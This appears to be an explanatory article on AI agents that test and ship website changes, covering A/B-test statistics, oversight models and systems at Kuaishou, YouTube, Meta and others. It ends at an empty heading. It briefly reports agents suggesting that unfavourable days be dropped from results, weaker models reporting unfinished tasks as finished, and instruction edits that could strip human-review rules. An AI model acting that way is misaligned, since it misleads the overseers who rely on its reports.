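# AI Systems That Test and Ship Changes to a Live Business Site Without Human Review of Each Change

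## What does it mean for an AI system to run a site by itself?

A site agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, often several models working together, that proposes, tests or ships changes to a business's website. Shipping a change means making it live for all visitors. Current site agents are built on large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Online businesses have long employed people to do the same work. Analysts study what visitors do, designers and programmers change the pages, and managers decide which changes to keep.

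To run a site by itself, an AI agent reads the data (sales figures, click records, customers' complaints), proposes a change, builds it, tests it on real visitors, and then ships or drops it. Systems in use divide the work in much this way. For example, *AgentX* (AgentX Team, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which separate agents propose changes, write the code and judge the live test.

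A system runs a site "by itself" when it carries a change through all five steps and no person approves that change before it goes live. This definition applies even if people chose the goal, set the limits or inspect the results afterwards.

### One change, from the data to the live site

In an invented example, an online shop has 20,000 visitors a day. Its conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, is 3%, and its average order is $60, so it takes 600 orders and $36,000 a day. Its site agent reads the records and finds that 2,000 visitors a day open the checkout form but only 600 finish it. Some customers have also complained that the form is tedious. The agent proposes to cut the form from twelve fields to seven, writes the code, and confirms on a private copy of the site that an order still goes through. That completes three of the five steps, but nobody yet knows whether the change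 is an improvement.

The shop's records cannot show whether a short form makes customers more likely to finish. Suppose the shop already shows one to customers with a saved address, and those customers finish more often. The short form may be the reason, or it may be that they have bought before and trust the shop. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), gives a real example of this problem. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users ran into more errors and also cancelled less, so adding crashes would not have reduced cancellations.

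The trap comes from what *Experiments, A/B Testing, and Causal Evidence* (2026), a textbook chapter on marketing evidence, presents as the fundamental problem: only one of a customer's two possible outcomes can ever be observed. A visitor sees either the old form or the new one, and nobody can find out what the same visitor would have done with the other.

An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing two groups of visitors. The software randomly assigns each visitor to the current page (the control) or the changed one (the variant), and returning visitors see the same version as before. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the form they see. Both versions run over the same days, so a holiday or an advertising campaign affects them equally.

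*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) recommends starting with a small share of visitors to catch serious errors, then moving to an even split, and running the test for at least a week to cover a full weekly cycle. The shop's agent therefore shows the new form to 5% of visitors, or 1,000 people, for a day. About 100 of them will reach the checkout, which is enough to expose a broken payment button but far too few to measure a change in sales. The agent then splits the traffic evenly for two weeks.

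Someone also has to choose the primary metric in advance. This is the number a change is meant to improve. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call it the overall evaluation criterion and advise using only one, which can be a weighted combination of several aims if necessary. They warn against using revenue alone, because a search engine that did so could fill its pages with advertisements. Tests therefore also have guardrail metrics, which are numbers that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. The shop uses conversion rate as its primary metric for this test, with refunds and page errors as guardrails. The results after two weeks are as follows, assuming for simplicity that every visit comes from a different person.

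| | Control (twelve fields) | Variant (seven fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Orders | 4,200 | 4,480 |
| Conversion rate | 3.00% | 3.20% |
| Revenue per visitor | $1.80 | $1.92 |
| Share of orders refunded so far | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Share of page views with an error | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The variant is ahead by 280 orders, but two groups of this size would differ somewhat even if both had seen the same form. Kohavi and Longbotham define the p-value as the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the change has no effect. Here it is about 0.002, so if the two forms were equally good, a gap at least this wide in either direction would turn up in roughly two tests out of a thousand. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest checking the testing system with an A/A test,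 in which both groups see the same page. A sound system will still report a significant difference in about 5% of such tests.

The opposite mistake is missing a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and experimenters commonly plan for 80%. The shop's two-week test has about that chance of detecting a true rise from 3% to 3.18%. For a true rise half as large, the chance falls below 30%. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, gains in key metrics usually come from many small changes worth between 0.1% and 2% each. The form's gain of nearly 7% is well above that range, and a shop this size would miss most ordinary improvements in a two-week test.

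The system can make the test slightly more sensitive by leaving out the nine in ten visitors who never open the checkout and so cannot have noticed the change. Among the 14,000 in each group who did open the checkout, 30% completed the old form and 32% the new one. The number of extra orders is the same, but the p-value drops to about 0.0003 because the other visitors no longer add noise to the comparison.

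The agent now ships the new form. If the measured gain holds, the shop will take 40 more orders a day, worth $2,400. The 95% confidence interval is about 14 to 66 extra orders a day. If the new form had done worse than the old one, or a guardrail had crossed its limit, the agent would have returned every visitor to the old form.

Most tested changes are dropped. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that the success rate is nearer 10% to 20% in heavily tuned products such as Google and Microsoft's search engine Bing. People are also bad at predicting which ideas will succeed. A Microsoft employee's suggestion for longer advertisement headlines on Bing waited more than six months before a developer tested it. It raised revenue by 12%, then worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.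 A reviewer may well notice that a proposed change is ugly, misleading or illegal, but is unlikely to be able to tell whether it will sell.

### Who decides: four arrangements

Once the test has ended, what happens to the shorter form depends on how the shop's staff oversee the agent.

The agent might only make recommendations. It reports that the form won, and a person decides whether to act on that. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that works much like this. It fetches and diagnoses test results and leaves the decision to launch with the experimenters. The team had expected demand for automated decisions, but the most common request was to look up results, at 45% of the total. Those users run experiments for a living, though, and a small shop owner with no analyst might want something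 else.

Under per-decision review, the agent can do everything up to the last step, then waits for a person to approve the change. *AURA* (2026) describes a tool that finds faults in recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. It states the rule as "A named human owns every change that ships." Engineers review the tool's findings, and its design treats dismissing a finding as a fully valid outcome of that review.

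A high volume of experiments strains this arrangement. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that improve YouTube's recommendations. They put the human workflow at one to ten experiments a week and the agents' at about a hundred. People still supply the first research idea and review the metrics at the end.

Under policy-level oversight, people set rules before the agent makes changes and review the results afterward. The shop's owner might write a policy that lets the agent change wording, layout and form fields, but never prices or the returns policy. It might also require that refunds rise by no more than half a percentage point, that every change start with 5% of visitors, and that the site return to its earlier state if errors climb. On Mondays, the owner reviews which changes shipped and how they performed. Nobody approved the shorter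 form, but the owner had decided what the agent could change, what would count as harm, and when to check the results.

The fourth arrangement is unmonitored deployment, in which changes go live and nobody inspects them before or after. It can run on the same software as policy-level oversight, and a shop can move into it just because the owner stops reading the Monday report. An outsider therefore learns little from knowing that no human approved a change, since that is true both of a shop with tight limits and an attentive owner and of a shop that everyone has forgotten about.

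Per-decision review can also become a formality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. It warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" by disengaged approvers. Even the observer, whose agent has the most autonomy, can read activity logs and stop the agent with an emergency switch. Policy-level oversight gives people more control than that, because they set the agent's limits and can change them. Unmonitored deployment gives them less, even if logs are kept, because nobody reads them.

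Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very able agent can be required to ask before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent has the tools to do. An agent that can only reword buttons, and does so without asking, has high autonomy and low agency. A shop owner can therefore set what the agent has access to separately from how often it must ask, and loosening one limit is a reason to consider tightening the other.

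The idea of grading automation by level is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and argues that more autonomous systems need stricter governance. On that view, if people stop reviewing each decision, the remaining oversight must be stricter.

### What older automation left to people

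Long before language models, software was changing live sites without a person approving each decision. The earliest precursor of the site agent is probably the bandit algorithm. For example, a shop's staff write three headlines for the front page. The algorithm starts by showing each one to a third of visitors, then shows the best-selling headline to a growing share of them. An ordinary A/B test keeps the shares fixed until the end. Staff don't approve each shift in traffic, but they have written and read every headline a visitor could see.

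Automated bidding for advertisements works within similar bounds. The shop gives an advertising platform a budget and a target cost per sale, and the platform's software decides how much to offer for each advertising slot. The software makes an enormous number of decisions, but each one only sets a price. In continuous deployment, a programmer's code goes live as soon as it passes a set of automatic checks, without a release manager's approval. A person still writes the code, and in many firms a colleague reads it first. Engineers have also automated A/B testing. *SEAByTE* (2022), a research system for this purpose, belongs to a line of work that links experiments into pipelines.

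In all of these, people supplied the options or limited them to a range. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) criticize bandits and related methods on these grounds, because they mostly search a space of settings that someone has defined beforehand. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier tools for improving machine-learning models, which choose from a "predefined menu", whereas a language model can write new options. Both teams are contrasting rival methods with their own systems, but the YouTube work supports the distinction. One of its agents rewrote the formula that defines success for the recommendation model, adding a signal for whether the user was actively engaged. People had still chosen the business metrics used to judge the result.

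The same system also needed explicit instructions to innovate. Without them, it drifted into trying a setting of 0.1 and then 0.11, as the older tools did.

A person can read all three headlines in a minute before the bandit starts, and the bandit can then never show a customer a sentence that nobody has read. A site agent has no fixed list of changes to check in advance. If told to get more people through the checkout, it might remove a field, pre-tick the newsletter box, or show the delivery charge only on the last page. Oversight therefore requires either a person to review each change as it comes or limits general enough to cover changes nobody has thought of yet.

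A site agent may also interpret the results, which older tools left to a fixed formula or an analyst. The Evaluation Agent in *AgentX* returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Daley and colleagues let their model choose which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number it reports. This protects the arithmetic but not the choice of what to compare. In some sessions with experimenters who hoped for a win, the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days. In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that designs the shorter form, runs the test, and then recommends leaving out the weekend on which the form lost.

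## How does a system turn data and feedback into a live change?

Turning a complaint about a tedious form into a live test, as in the example shop, takes a good deal of engineering in a working system. *AgentX*, which a team at Kuaishou published in June 2026, is one of the fullest public accounts of such a system. The team's agents change the code and settings that determine which videos and advertisements each user of the Kuaishou app sees. Users notice these changes less than they would a new checkout form, but the route from data to live change is much the same. All figures about the system below come from its developers.

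### Choosing what to test

An engineer starts with a loose request, such as increasing the time people spend watching without making the app worse for them. One agent turns the request into a brief that lists the main objective, the parts of the system that may be changed, the forbidden changes, the guardrails and anything still unclear. The agent then drafts ideas in batches of up to five.

The agent draws on four kinds of evidence: records of past experiments, a reference guide to the company's own code, analyses of user data, and findings from research papers. Each can catch a different mistake. An idea that looks new may have failed last year under another name, and the experiment records will show it. An idea for some small group of users may be pointless because the group is too small to matter, which a database query can settle. The agent therefore weighs the four sources afresh for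 every idea:

E = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃ + α₄e₄

Each e is a number between 0 and 1 for how well one source supports the idea, and the four weights α add up to 1. The result then enters a total score:

S = λ₁O + λ₂B + λ₃F + λ₄H + λ₅E − λ₆R

Here O is how well the idea fits the objective, B is whether it makes business sense, F is whether it can be built, and H is whether the instructions are complete enough to hand on. R is risk, which covers repeats of earlier work, overly broad changes and unsafe trade-offs. The λs set how much each term counts. Several of the terms are matters of judgement, so the score is useful for ranking ideas but not for forecasting what they will earn.

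A separate agent audits the ideas and can pass at most two per round. Promising ideas that need more data wait for it, and those that depend on technology the company doesn't have yet go onto a backlog. A person then approves, revises, defers or rejects each remaining idea.

### Writing the code

The next agent writes the code. Mistakes that crash a program are easy to catch, so the developers worry more about silent ones. The agent could invent a data field with a plausible name, and the code would look reasonable to a reader but use meaningless data. In another case, it wrote a correct scoring rule but did not connect it to the system that serves videos, so the rule had no effect. An A/B test of that rule would compare two identical versions, and the idea would be discarded without having been tried.

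The safeguards are mostly ordinary software. The agent has to look up every field name before using it, and a checking program rejects commands that don't exist. Each new behaviour has a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without new code, and the flag is off by default. Before anyone merges the code, the agent does a trial run on a separate copy with the flag forced on, then another on the clean version. The developers also grade the agent's code on eight kinds of fault. Invented fields carry the most weight, at 22%, and any need for a person to step in carries 18%.

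For its parallel work on new recommendation models, the team has a rule that the language model is "permitted to be wrong only on judgment". In the example shop, the agent could decide for itself that seven fields are enough, but it would have to look up the name of the address field.

### Reaching real users

Before a change goes live, software checks that it affects only settings on a whitelist, which names the settings the agents may alter. The shop could include form fields and button text but leave out prices. The software would then block a price rise even if an agent gave persuasive reasons for it.

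Kuaishou runs many experiments at once, and two that change the same setting would interfere with each other, so the agent searches for a group of users that no other experiment is using. It assigns people by account if they are logged in and by device if they aren't, so each person keeps seeing the same version. When it can choose between groups, it picks ones that behaved similarly before the test. The system releases the change to a small share of users first, monitors it for a minimum period, and halts the rollout if the service becomes unstable.

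A test can appear to show an effect only because one group has a few more people who watch for hours every day whatever the app shows them. To correct for this, the agent uses a method called CUPED, which subtracts the part of each user's result that their earlier behaviour predicted. If there is no usable history, the agent makes simpler comparisons between the groups. It leaves out the current day because that day's data are incomplete, and if other data are missing, it shortens or moves the period it examines.

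### Keep, extend or discard

The agent that judges the test marks a change KEEP only if the change improves the primary metric by at least a minimum amount, the improvement is statistically significant, and the change does no unacceptable damage elsewhere.

Each line of business has its own guardrails, and the system combines several business objectives into one composite score of long-term value. A fall in one guardrail metric is not automatically unacceptable, because gains elsewhere can make up for it. The developers allow these trade-offs because noise would otherwise block too many good ideas. If a harmless change faces 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. However, the composite score can hide a real loss, especially one that affects a small group of users.

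Severe damage still blocks a change. A moderate breach goes to a person, who can let the change through as an exception if the gain is large enough. The hardest cases therefore tend to reach the reviewer when the change already shows a large gain. The monitoring agent's published instructions are stricter for experiments that run on both of Kuaishou's apps, where a guardrail violation on either app rules out a KEEP.

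One experiment shows how a verdict feeds the next attempt. The aim was to raise watch time by favouring videos that people share, save or replay. The first version multiplied a video's existing score B by (1 + βP), where P measured those reactions and β was a fixed weight. Watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be reliable, and the number of active devices dipped by 0.023%. The agent's diagnosis was that people also share clickbait. Its second version was

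S = B × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

so that reactions counted only above a threshold τ, and their weight β(u) depended on how active the user was. B was also now a score built around watch time. This version raised watch time by 0.071% with the guardrails stable, and the system stored the lesson that the constraints had made the difference. The diagnosis may well be right, but the agent had changed three things at once, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

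### Remembering failures and rewriting instructions

The system files each failed test by cause, objective, type of user and kind of change, and the agents check these records before proposing anything new. For example, if favouring certain videos for occasional users once hurt retention, a similar proposal counts as high-risk.

Such a memory can also preserve mistakes. If a test is too small to detect a real improvement, the system records a good idea as a failure and later agents avoid it. To guard against wrong lessons in its model research, the team requires at least two independent runs to support each lesson, and a separate agent then tries to refute the explanation. In one trial, a new component appeared to improve a model's accuracy score by 0.0003. The training records showed that the component had effectively been switched off throughout, so the system didn't count the gain. After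 a one-line fix, the improvement was 0.0022.

The system also revises the instructions of its own agents. An evaluator reads records of past work and writes a critique, for instance that proposals don't explain how a change would lead to the business result. A second agent edits the instructions to address the critique. The system then runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks, and adopts the new ones only if they score higher and pass a safety check. Part of that check is confirming that the new instructions keep the rules on human review, which an edit could otherwise remove.

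In one series of five revisions, the idea-writing agent's score rose from 75% to 98%. Another language model judged how well the proposals met a checklist, so the score is weak evidence of whether users liked the results. The evaluator also makes mistakes. In one coding case, its misdiagnosis led to an edit that cut the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5. The system compares the old and new versions to keep such edits out.

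### What three weeks produced

For three weeks, the developers ran three copies of the system, which they call workers. The workers produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review and 100 went live as tests. Ten of those qualified for full rollout. That 10% success rate is at the bottom of the range that Kohavi, Tang and Xu give for heavily tuned products.

The developers conclude that the main obstacle is logistics, because 64.7% of the rejected ideas needed a setting that another experiment was already using. Only 1.2% were rejected as weak or risky. However, each rejected idea is counted under only one reason, chosen in a fixed order that puts conflicts first and weak ideas nearly last, so a weak idea that also had a conflict counts as a conflict. Since 90 of the 100 tests then failed to qualify, weak ideas were probably more common than the 1.2% figure suggests.

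| Per worker, per week | AgentX | Engineer working manually |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes fit for full rollout | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in time spent in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that reach rollout | 2.7% | 5.1% |

Eight of the ten successful changes were in the app's main feed. The developers claim these eight increased the time users spend in the app by a combined 0.561%, and they credit the other two with over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. Per worker, the system produced almost 14 times as many successful changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time. This implies that an engineer's successful change added, on average, about 3.7 times as much app time as one of the system's.

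The comparison is also limited because engineers choose their ideas by hand, so they and the system weren't working from the same material. The table also omits the hours that people spent reviewing the system's output. The weekly number of successes rose from two to five over the period, which the developers attribute to the system's self-improvement, but with numbers this small, luck could account for much of the increase.

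Live tests were also the hardest stage to pass in the separate study of new recommendation models. Of 180 completed experiments, 104 beat the baseline on stored data. The team tested 22 of them on real users. Five did well, and two qualified for rollout.

People still approved ideas, created each experiment on the company's testing platform, authorised the staged rollout and decided how to handle moderate guardrail breaches. As in YouTube's system, the agents did most of the work, but people decided whether to launch.

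### Putting a price on harm

A second Kuaishou system, A/B Agent (August 2026), tunes recommendations of short videos that sell goods and makes the trade-off between gains and harm explicit. It stores information in two trees. The first holds past strategies, filed by business area, place in the app, stage of the recommendation process and objective. This helps the agent avoid reusing a strategy that shares the same words but belongs to a different part of the app.

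The second tree holds the current series of experiments. The starting version is the root, and each modification adds a branch from the version it changes. The agent compares a version with its parent to see the effect of one modification, and compares two versions with the same parent to see which alternative is better. It keeps adjusting a branch that is doing well. If progress stalls or a guardrail metric worsens, it looks in the first tree for a different approach.

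Jiang and colleagues give each experiment a score:

U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum adds up the changes Δⱼ in the core metrics, each multiplied by a weight w. The second adds up the guardrail losses, and a guardrail that improves contributes zero. The number λ sets how heavily losses count against gains.

Suppose the example shop's agent tests a banner for a limited-time offer. The numbers here are invented, and the weights are 1. Sales rise by 3%, or $1,080 a day, and the number of returning visitors falls by 1%. With λ = 2, the score is 3 − 2 × 1 = +1 and the agent keeps the banner. With λ = 4, the score is 3 − 4 × 1 = −1 and the agent drops it. The test can measure both changes, but no amount of data can determine how many lost customers a sale is worth. A person decides that by choosing λ, and that choice also determines whether the agent keeps every later change with a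 similar trade-off.

Before computing the score, the system multiplies each measured change by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how certain the measurement is. This stops a lucky jump in sales from dominating the score, but it also makes uncertain harm count for less. If the fall in returning visitors is noisy and gets a confidence of 0.5, the banner scores 3 − 4 × 0.5 = +1 even with λ = 4. Sales show up the same day, but it takes weeks to see whether visitors return, so measurements of this kind of harm will often be less certain.

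In the live trial, each round ran on 10% of traffic. An expert took 14 days and ten rounds to reach a final strategy, and the agent took eight days and five rounds.

| Change against the control | Expert's final strategy | Agent's final strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales value | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) |
| Orders | +2.25% (0.65 to 3.85) | +1.05% (−0.43 to 2.54) |
| Guardrail: watch time | −0.09% (−0.26 to 0.07) | +0.08% (−0.08 to 0.23) |
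| Guardrail: live-stream sales | −0.64% (−1.99 to 0.71) | +0.81% (−0.43 to 2.05) |
| Guardrail: sales across the platform | +0.40% (−0.26 to 1.06) | +0.19% (−0.38 to 0.76) |
| Guardrail: orders across the platform | +0.03% (−0.31 to 0.36) | +0.29% (−0.01 to 0.59) |

The agent's strategy very likely raised sales in its own part of the app, but it is much less clear that it beat the expert's. The difference between the two is 2.15 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −1.6 to +5.9 if these are independent 95% intervals. The intervals for all four guardrails include zero, so the data are compatible with a small loss on each, although Jiang and colleagues stress that all four improved. The central estimates imply that customers spent nearly 4% more per order and placed only about 1% more orders.

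The five rounds may also have been too short. If they ran one after another within eight days, none covered the full week that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend. Human experts could stop a strategy that endangered the system, but they didn't alter strategies or judge their benefits.

### Adding what customers write

Both Kuaishou systems learn from past experiments and from what users do. Neither account lists customers' own words among its inputs. That is a gap, because behaviour data show that 1,400 of the shop's visitors abandon the checkout each day, but not why. Customers sometimes give their reasons in reviews, support tickets and survey answers.

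The clearest example of a system that turns such text into code comes from PostHog, a company that sells software for analysing how people use websites and apps. The account is the company's own, and no controlled trial supports it. According to PostHog's *What if your product built itself?*, the system collects error reports, customer messages and recordings of visits, and discards messages that seem designed to manipulate it. It then has to work out which of the rest concern the same problem.

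The developers first converted each item's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped items whose numbers were close. This failed because it grouped items by form instead of subject. It put a checkout error with a sign-up error because both were technical logs, and left a customer's message about the broken sign-up on its own. The developers now have a language model describe what each item is about in a few short search queries, and they group items by matching those queries. This puts the customer's message with the error that caused it.

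Once a group has enough weight, another agent investigates by reading the code and looking up related data, such as the logs from a recorded visit. PostHog's *Our session replays are opening their own pull requests* describes a user who searched for a property, got no results and gave up, although the match was under another tab. The agent checked the wider data and found that 673 people had made the same mistake with the word "email" alone, which raised the problem's priority.

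The agent responds to a problem by writing a fix, waiting for more evidence or referring it to a person. Error logs are the easiest to act on because they point to a specific fault. Customer messages tend to be vaguer, and the problems they describe tend to have many possible solutions. According to PostHog, an agent that receives a report as general as "onboarding is broken" will change something anyway, so the system has to filter such reports out. A person decides whether to merge each fix. PostHog's *The self-improving loop* adds a final step, in which the system checks whether the metric the change was meant to improve has moved.

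Customers who write in are not a fair sample, because writing takes time and people mostly do it when they are angry, delighted or already owed something. A buyer whose parcel is late has an order number and a reason to complain, but a first-time visitor who can't get the payment button to work will usually go to another shop. PostHog's *Anatomy of a pull request* gives a made-up example in which a checkout fault affects dozens of users but produces two support tickets.

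Counting complaints can therefore put problems in the wrong order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop's checkout fails for 400 visitors a day on older phones, and one of them writes in. Another 40 customers a day find the returns form confusing, and ten of them write in. Ranking by complaints would put the returns form first, even though the checkout failure affects ten times as many people. The system can use behaviour data to correct the count, and the messages to help explain what the data mean.

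Behaviour data can also miss problems. In the sales figures, a customer who overlooks a delivery charge and pays it looks the same as a satisfied one. A later complaint may be the only sign of the problem, so a system that uses written feedback only to find where people fail to buy will miss it. The changes PostHog wants its agents to make include "conversion tweaks", but its worked cases are repairs of faults, where the customer and the business want the same thing.

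### From a stated goal to a live page

In 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, published a design closer to the example shop. It gives instructions for building a site agent from AWS's DevOps Agent, its coding tool Kiro, and LaunchDarkly, a service that manages feature flags and experiments. The demonstration is a small online shop. A team picks a metric and a target, such as a 10% increase in the share of visitors who add a product to their cart, and the agent works towards it on a schedule. Once a person has confirmed the goal, the agent carries out every later step without waiting for approval unless something fails.

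The agent proposes a change, creates a flag that is off, and has Kiro write the code behind it. An automated review checks the code, and if it hasn't passed after three attempts, the agent has to ask for help. An A/B test then includes 10% of visitors, half of whom see the new version. If the new version wins, LaunchDarkly shows it to 20%, 30% and 40% of visitors in turn and then to everyone. If errors rise along the way, LaunchDarkly switches the flag off, which restores the old page within seconds. The team can't choose the error rate as the goal because the system needs it as an independent check.

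AWS also put the firmest limits outside the language model. The agent can change only one code repository and one application, because its tools can't reach any others. If these limits were only written instructions, the model might interpret them incorrectly.

The demonstration can't show whether the agent proposes good changes, because no real visitors were involved. The rise in the add-to-cart rate from 20.1% to 37.9% reflects how the developers programmed the simulated visitors. The developers also faked a surge in errors to test the automatic rollback, which worked. The agent then recorded the rollback as an outcome and proposed a revised change, although there was presumably nothing wrong with the original.

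Simulated visitors also arrive much faster than real ones. The published instructions suggest calling a test inconclusive if it shows nothing after, for example, 30 minutes. In the example shop, 10% of half an hour's traffic is about 40 people. The checkout test needed 140,000 visitors for each version, which would have taken 140 days at 1,000 a day per version.

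## Which systems are in use, and who still decides?

AWS tested its design on simulated visitors. At YouTube, agents already choose, start and end tests on real viewers, but people review the results before a launch. Most published results come from recommender systems like YouTube's, at companies with very high traffic. Companies that sell similar products to ordinary shops make bolder claims and publish much less evidence.

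### YouTube's fast and slow loops

Wang and colleagues' system works on the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A change to that model can take days or weeks to show its effect on viewers, and live tests use up traffic, so the system first screens ideas on stored data and tests only the best ones live.

The offline agent, or fast loop, runs every five minutes. It proposes changes, trains models that include them, and scores the results on stored data. The online agent, or slow loop, runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, starts live tests of the best ones, collects the results, and ends any test whose candidate has dropped out of the top group. Both agents use a shared journal of past experiments, so the fast loop can avoid changes that score well on stored data but fail with viewers.

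The offline agent has three specialised roles. One changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns. Another changes the model's internal structure, and the third changes the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation. Wang and colleagues separated the roles because an agent that had to read the whole codebase began to make things up.

The live results below have 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows come from a second part of YouTube, where the team used the same system.

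| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on that part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| New model structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
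| Rewritten reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Second part: new optimiser | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Second part: new model structure | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Six of the nine changes clearly raised the YouTube-wide metric, by between 0.03% and 0.08%. Two of the other three made training faster, so a result near zero was good enough for them. Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics, so it is hard to judge what viewers gained.

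Gains this small are normal for a product that engineers have tuned for years. Wang and colleagues compared them with the gains from all launches on the watch page over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the narrower one. But the comparison covers only changes that were good enough to launch. At about 100 experiments a week, the agents also had many more chances than engineers to find a good change. Without a count of failed tests, nobody can tell whether the agents' typical idea was better or worse than an engineer's.

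The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of an engineer's pay. But training and running each candidate model costs the same whether an engineer or the language model proposed it, so the computing bill grows with the number of experiments. Wang and colleagues also put engineers' time at zero hours per experiment, down from one to ten, though this presumably excludes the final review.

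People handle the first research idea and the final review. In between, the online agent assigns viewers to tests without asking, so some viewers see the effects of changes that no person has approved. The agent's published instructions include a guardrail against letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. Unlike AWS's firmest limits, this guardrail is only a written instruction to the model. If the model fails to follow it, the final review can still prevent a launch, but the viewers in the test will already have been affected.

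### When an agent rewrites the reward

The reward matters more than most settings because the recommender learns to predict it and ranks videos by that prediction. The old formula added two factors and multiplied the sum by a third. The agent multiplied the result by its new signal for active engagement, so that signal scales the credit for everything the old formula counted.

When an agent changes a page in the example shop, the owner can see everything it did by looking at a seven-field form. A new reward, by contrast, changes what the recommender optimizes for, and the recommender then reorders videos for every viewer in ways that nobody can list in advance. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that changed the product-ranking software to count browsing time as a success. The page design would stay the same, but customers would see different products at the top.

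A new reward is also harder to check on stored data. The system normally compares models by their prediction error, but a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that also predicts satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The agent therefore uses substitutes, such as how well the model's predictions match the videos people watched for a long time. If long watching is a poor sign of satisfaction, this check won't reveal it.

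Some of the agent's ideas for rewards come from correlations in the logs, such as longer watch times for videos that people share. These correlations could mislead in the same way as the link between crashes and loyalty in Office 365. The live test is the main protection, but it can only detect harm that shows up in the metrics people chose to measure.

The agent was also good at adjusting an existing reward. Engineers had tried for several months to find settings that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the narrower one, without success. The agent found a combination of four settings in two weeks, using only live tests.

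### More checkpoints at Google Discover and Meta

*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited system for Google Discover, a feed of recommended content. A recommender gives each item several scores, such as relevance and quality, and a set of weights determines how much each score counts. One agent proposes new weights and another criticises them. A third sets up the A/B test and collects the results, and two more turn the results into lessons for the next round. The agents adjust these weights but don't rewrite the models, so they have less agency, in Feng and colleagues' sense, than YouTube's agents.

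Wu and colleagues claim that the system no longer needs human effort, but the workflow they describe requires users to review each test before it starts, whereas YouTube's review comes at the end. Reviewers at Discover can protect the people who would be in the test, but they have to judge a proposal before there are any results.

The system's changes to the first ranking stage raised two engagement metrics by 0.75% and 0.90%. Without the critic, the gains were 0.29% and 0.26%. Changes to the last stage increased a measure of the feed's diversity by 3.43% and slightly raised engagement. Wu and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

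Meta has more checkpoints in its system for the models that rank advertisements. According to *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), an engineer can stop the agent at the end of every stage. The engineer approves or replaces the idea, then confirms the planned experiments and their computing budget. After the runs, the engineer checks the results and statistics, then revises the proposal before it goes through Meta's usual review.

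A-MLE cut one experimental model's prediction error by 0.44% with a single idea and by 2.56% when it combined ideas from several sources. Gao and colleagues measured these gains on stored data and report no live test, so their work doesn't show whether users or advertisers benefited. They also report that engineers completed "multiple times" as many rounds of work with A-MLE, but give no number.

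The agent sometimes called functions that didn't exist, treated temporary computer faults as evidence that an idea had failed, or promoted a candidate after a single lucky training run. When the team tried weaker language models, some reported unfinished tasks as finished. Other safeguards supplemented the engineers at the checkpoints. Automatic checks caught the invented functions before training began, and a rule requiring unstable runs to be repeated reduced the hasty promotions.

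Other recent systems also leave launches to people. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents research, build and evaluate new recommendation models, but engineers choose which ones to test live, and people decide on full release after a review. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report 636 completed experiments in about 25 days at Kuaishou. They define autonomy as continuing research without a new request each time, within "human-controlled deployment gates".

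### Products for ordinary shops and sites

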